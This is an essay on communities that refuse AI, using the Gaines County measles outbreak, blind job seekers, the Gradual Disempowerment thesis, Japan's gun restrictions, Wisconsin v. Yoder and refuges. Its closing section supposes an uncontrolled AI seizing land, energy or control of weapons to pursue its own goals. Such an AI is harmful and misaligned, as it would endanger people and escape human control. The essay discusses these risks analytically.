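On January 29, 2025, health officials in West Texas learned that an unvaccinated child in Gaines County had measles. The virus was spreading through close-knit, undervaccinated Mennonite communities, according to PBS's *Texas says measles outbreak that sickened 762 people is over*. About 82% of children in the county had the vaccine, but in some schools as few as 46% did, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Disparities Highlighted in MMR Vaccine Uptake by School in Texas, Research Shows* (2025).

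*Notes from the Field*, by Crisp, Milton and colleagues, describes the first month, when Texas confirmed 207 cases. The patients' median age was seven, and 201 of them had no record of vaccination, including one child who died. Officials held 33 vaccination clinics in the region but gave only about 275 doses. Many of the people investigators interviewed wouldn't name their contacts or even the members of their household, so officials couldn't trace the virus and probably missed many cases. Community members said they distrusted outside institutions and preferred to solve problems among themselves.

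That independence also left some children outside ordinary precautions. Officials recommended that schools ask exposed pupils without proof of immunity to stay home for 21 days. The policy did not cover children taught at home or in unaccredited private schools.

By the time the measles outbreak ended in August, Texas had confirmed 762 cases, 99 people had been hospitalized and two school-aged children had died (Texas Department of State Health Services, *Texas announces end of West Texas measles outbreak*, 2025). Fox News reported that 414 of the cases were in Gaines County, so nearly half were elsewhere. *Measles Update* (Mathis, Raines and colleagues, 2025) traces an outbreak in Chihuahua, Mexico, to a resident who caught measles after traveling to Gaines County. PBS reported that the Chihuahua outbreak had reached 3,854 cases and 13 deaths by August.

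In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (2026) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their status as countries that had eliminated measles. In each country the same strain had circulated for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). The outbreak in Gaines County, Texas, was not the only cause, since at least 19 US states had outbreaks in 2025, but it shows how much a local refusal can harm people who had no part in it, including the refusers' own children.

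### Where the comparison with AI fails

Refusing to use AI is unlike refusing a vaccine. Using a chatbot doesn't make anyone immune to a dangerous AI system, and may make a person easier to mislead. No level of AI use would give a community herd immunity, so it is unfair to accuse people of endangering their neighbors simply by abstaining.

Computer security is a partial exception. If AI became the best way to detect intruders and a clinic refused to use it, criminals could break into its computers and then attack the hospital that shares its records. Selective adoption would deal with this, because the clinic could accept AI for security and still refuse it for diagnosis.

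Two lessons from Gaines County do apply to AI. First, a national average can hide clusters of people who avoid it. If one adult in five avoids AI and they are spread evenly, most have a relative who can look something up or deal with an automated office for them, but if they all live together, there may be nobody to ask. Second, distrust slows help. A community that avoids AI as part of avoiding outsiders may be the last to hear that criminals are cloning relatives' voices for telephone scams, and its members may not want to report the thefts.

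### Staying out and being shut out

The more common danger for non-users is that employers, banks and public offices stop serving them well. It can then be hard to tell people who refused AI from people whom AI shut out.

For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*, Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people in mid-2024 about looking for work. The job search was already difficult for them, and the paper cites research in which only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers could complete applications on their own. Many employers now also use AI to screen applications before anyone reads them.

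One participant didn't use AI in their job search because they preferred that employers not use it either, and they hoped to help set a standard. They feared that software would reject every applicant who couldn't drive, while a human reader might still call. Their refusal is principled but gives them no leverage, because employers don't need applicants to use AI and can keep screening them with it.

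Other participants used AI to get past employers' AI screening. One pasted job descriptions into a tool that counts words, then put the most frequent words into her cover letters. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords an employer's software would look for. One of the two also tried LinkedIn's tool for writing professional profiles, but it kept listing programming languages she had never learned among her skills.

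Imteyaz and colleagues regard deliberate non-use as a real choice, but they also call it "entangled with exclusion." A sighted applicant who declines an AI tool can still fill in a form by hand, but a blind applicant may decline a tool that never worked properly with a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) and have no easy way to complete the form without it. One participant avoided AI and still found a job through an informational interview and a relative's help with a résumé, a route that depends on knowing the right people.

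Seventeen interviews can't establish how often screening software rejects blind applicants, and the participants were mostly guessing at how it worked. They were also fairly comfortable with technology, so people with fewer technical skills probably have a harder time.

### What non-use costs

The evidence that non-users earn less because they don't use AI is still weak. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on either through 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. In 2025 the consulting firm PwC reported that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56% more than similar jobs that didn't. But that figure includes specialists who build AI, and employers may ask for AI skills mainly in jobs that would pay well anyway.

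The evidence of a gap in output is better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom received suggestions from AI. Those who did resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced agents gained far more, and the best hardly gained at all. So a beginner who refused such a tool would look slow beside other beginners, while an expert would lose little by refusing it. Both studies used much weaker AI than companies have now, so the gaps may have grown.

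Refusing can also become harder because of what other people do. As British customers moved to online banking, banks closed more than 6,000 branches in the decade after 2015, and people who had never banked online lost their branches too. AI could lead to similar closures of offices and phone lines staffed by people. Suppose an office costs $200,000 a year to run and serves 10,000 people, or $20 each. If 9,500 of them switch to an AI service and the running costs stay the same, the office costs $400 for each remaining person. A company would probably close the office, and a government would be tempted to.

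### The right to a human

Laws can keep some human service available. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, such as when a person has consented, but even then the person can ask for a human to review the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that lets customers of large companies ask to speak to a person. A similar law would help the Gur families whose rabbis forbid them to talk to automated customer service.

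The United States has no general right of this kind. A nonbinding White House document in 2022 listed human alternatives among its principles for AI. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules, due to apply from January 2027, that let people opt out of some automated decisions or appeal to a human.

These rights protect less than a committed refuser might want. The EU rule applies only to decisions with no real human involvement, so it doesn't cover a loan officer who reads an AI recommendation, thinks about it and agrees. The applicant is still exposed to AI second-hand. A human service can also be legal but useless if it takes six weeks when the AI takes a minute. To protect refusers properly, a law would have to set standards for speed and price, and someone would have to pay for the staff. Religious refusers have allies in the many disabled and older people who need the same service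 for different reasons.

### When institutions no longer need people

A legal right lasts only as long as those in power are willing to uphold it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove one of their main reasons to uphold such rights, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

They begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees it. People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes. But institutions also serve people because they need people. Companies need workers, and pay for labor makes up about 60% of US GDP. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

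If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, employers and governments no longer need those people. Strikers lose their leverage, and so do officials and soldiers who might refuse a cruel order. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies becomes like an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

Competition works against anyone who limits their use of AI. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. A country that keeps people in charge of its army or economy may fall behind its rivals. Money and influence pass to those who adopt AI, who can use both to shape laws and public attitudes in favor of still more AI. Kulveit and colleagues think this could continue until people can no longer command resources or change what institutions do.

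A community that refuses AI could fall far behind the rest of the country economically even if its own income grows. Suppose refusers earn 10% of a country's income, their income grows by 1% a year and everyone else's grows by 5%. After 30 years the refusers earn 35% more than before, but their share of national income has fallen to 3.3%. Many of them might not mind, since people who choose a plain life don't judge it by their share of the economy. But if the price of farmland rises as fast as national income, their earnings will buy only a third as much land as before, which would make it harder for Amish parents with five children, for example, to help them all start farms.

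### Would people let it happen?

Two fair objections are that governments already look after many people whose labor they don't need, such as retirees, and that Norway is still a democracy after half a century of oil wealth. But retirees have votes and working relatives, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it had oil. No state has yet been able to run without its people, so Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to underrate how much a state's dependence on them matters. Norway's example suggests that people should secure their rights before the wealth arrives.

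The competitive pressure is also avoidable. People who abstain alone are at a disadvantage, but a rule that binds all the competitors removes it. The Hollywood writers' contract does this within one industry. Countries would find it much harder, because no union or government can bind them all.

The argument also leaves careful people with an unpleasant choice. A hospital that replaces its staff with AI stays in business but makes institutions a little less dependent on people, while one that refuses helps preserve that dependence but may close. If the most conscientious organizations refuse and fail, the least conscientious will end up running the AI.

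Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that could stop the decline. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, debate what it means and organize. He cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters as evidence that people seldom accept disruptive machines quietly.

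Jedlička expects hostile blocs to form between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on AI companies, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work, status or control over their lives. The groups could move further apart because some people grow attached to AI companions while others push back when they feel a machine is limiting their freedom. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's reaction to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to change what developers build or how governments control it.

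The moratoriums and election campaigns of 2026 support Jedlička's claim that the public won't stay passive, but they don't show that resistance will be strong enough. He offers no way to predict when a backlash will succeed, accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and doesn't rule out disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but they expect that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. Both accounts could be right about different periods. Resistance has a much better chance while companies still need workers and governments still need human police than it will afterwards.

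Peaceful refusers could suffer in such a conflict even if they took no part. Governments that feel threatened tolerate less dissent. In 1918 the US Army imprisoned two Hutterite brothers, members of a pacifist group related to the Mennonites, for refusing to serve. Both died that year, and hostility drove most Hutterites to Canada. If a government came to see AI as essential to national survival, it might view communities that reject AI with similar suspicion, especially after an attack by anti-AI radicals.

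### Japan and the gun

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603, restricted firearms, a decisive military technology, for more than two centuries. Traders had introduced European guns in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then turned back to the sword. The shoguns brought gunmaking under central control and bought fewer guns each year. Perrin thought samurai disliked a weapon that let a barely trained peasant kill a skilled swordsman from a distance. He took Japan as proof that a society can choose to give up a technology.

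Japan never gave up guns, although the shoguns limited who could make and use them and Japanese gun design stagnated. The historian David Howell showed that villagers kept many guns, mainly to protect crops from animals. Lords also kept guns in their armories. After the government crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, so its armies had little reason to buy better weapons.

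Japan could safely restrict foreign contact as long as no stronger power challenged it. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogun's officials signed a treaty. Further treaties in 1858 limited Japan's control over its own tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. The shogunate collapsed within ten years.

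Perry's advantage over Japan came from steam engines, heavy naval guns and the industry behind them, so keeping more old-fashioned guns would not have saved Japan. China had never given up firearms, yet Britain had defeated it a decade earlier. Japan's wider isolation probably mattered more than its gun laws.

Japan also recovered quickly. It bought foreign ships, hired foreign experts and defeated Russia in 1905. Communities that refuse AI might catch up faster, since starting to use a chatbot is much easier than building a navy. But Japan had about fifty years and foreign suppliers who were willing to sell. A country that gave up advanced AI while its rivals did not might have much less time, and the rivals could refuse to sell it their best systems.

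### An exemption that outsiders granted

The Amish have never had an army and depend on American law for protection. Their best-known legal victory shows how much of that protection comes from other people.

Wisconsin required children to attend school until age 16. Three fathers from Amish and related churches kept their children out after eighth grade because they believed high school would draw the children away from the faith. A court fined each father $5. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had violated their religious freedom.

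Amish churches discourage lawsuits, so outsiders organized the defense, and a Lutheran pastor led a committee to support it. Chief Justice Warren Burger gave great weight to the community's record of living apart for centuries, obeying the law, supporting itself and training its teenagers for useful work. He also wrote that a personal philosophy like Henry David Thoreau's would not earn the same protection, so parents who keep their children away from AI for secular reasons can't rely on the case. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had not asked most of the children what they wanted.

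The court set a limit ten years later in *United States v. Lee* (1982), when it refused to excuse an Amish employer from paying Social Security taxes for his workers, partly because the tax system couldn't function if every religious group could opt out. Judges and legislators generally tolerate a refusal more easily when few people take part and it places little burden on others.

The *Yoder* precedent has grown stronger. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on it to let religious parents remove their children from lessons with LGBTQ-themed storybooks. That December the Court told a lower court to reconsider a challenge by Amish parents and schools to New York's vaccine requirement. A ruling for the Amish could protect their independence but also leave their schools more vulnerable to measles.

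AI could affect whether the reasoning in *Yoder* still holds. Burger accepted that eight grades and practical training prepared Amish teenagers for life, including those who left the church. If most jobs outside the community come to require skill with AI, a state could argue that those who leave need more schooling than the Amish provide. But if AI does most of those jobs by itself, a state might care less about what anyone learns.

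### Could refusers be a refuge?

Some people hope that communities with little technology could carry humanity through a disaster. The philosopher Nick Beckstead examined a related idea, shelters stocked and staffed for survival, in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015). Humanity's recovery would depend on such a refuge only if a disaster killed or disabled nearly everyone outside, spared those inside, and left them able to rebuild. Beckstead thought relatively few disasters would meet these conditions, because most would leave many survivors elsewhere and some would destroy the refuge too. Bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples also provide some of this protection already.

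By these standards, the Amish have advantages. There are far more of them than any bunker could hold, and they can farm with horses. But they lack the isolation a refuge needs, because they live among other Americans, buy fuel, steel and medicine from them, and would face hungry neighbors in a general collapse.

Their prospects depend on what goes wrong.

| Disaster | Would non-use help? | What refusers would still need |
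|---|---|---|
| AI services fail for weeks | Yes | Fuel, cash and hospitals that can work without AI |
| People shut AI down after a serious accident | Yes, and refusers could teach others | Skilled workers in many trades |
| Criminals use AI to make a pandemic virus | Only if the community is also isolated | Quarantine and outside medicine |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | Little | The new rulers' tolerance |
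| Uncontrolled AI turns against people | No | Protection they can't provide themselves |

Refusal could protect people best if AI services failed. If the companies that run chatbots went bankrupt or an attack disabled their data centers, an Amish carpenter would keep working as long as he had lumber, while an accountant who relied on AI would have to wait. Refusers with the right skills could also make a deliberate shutdown easier to accept, because a society loses less by turning AI off if some of its people can still work without it.

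A pandemic would be much more dangerous. An engineered virus could reach people who had never used a computer, and the measles outbreak in Gaines County shows how fast an infection can spread through a close-knit group that distrusts outside medicine. To survive, a community would have to keep away from infected people, and avoiding software would not help it do that.

Uncontrolled AI would be worse still. Beckstead gave runaway AI as an example of a disaster that a refuge probably couldn't survive. A system that seized land, energy or control of weapons to pursue its own goals would have no reason to spare people who had never used it. It might ignore a remote farm for a while because the farmers posed no threat, but they could do nothing to make that last.
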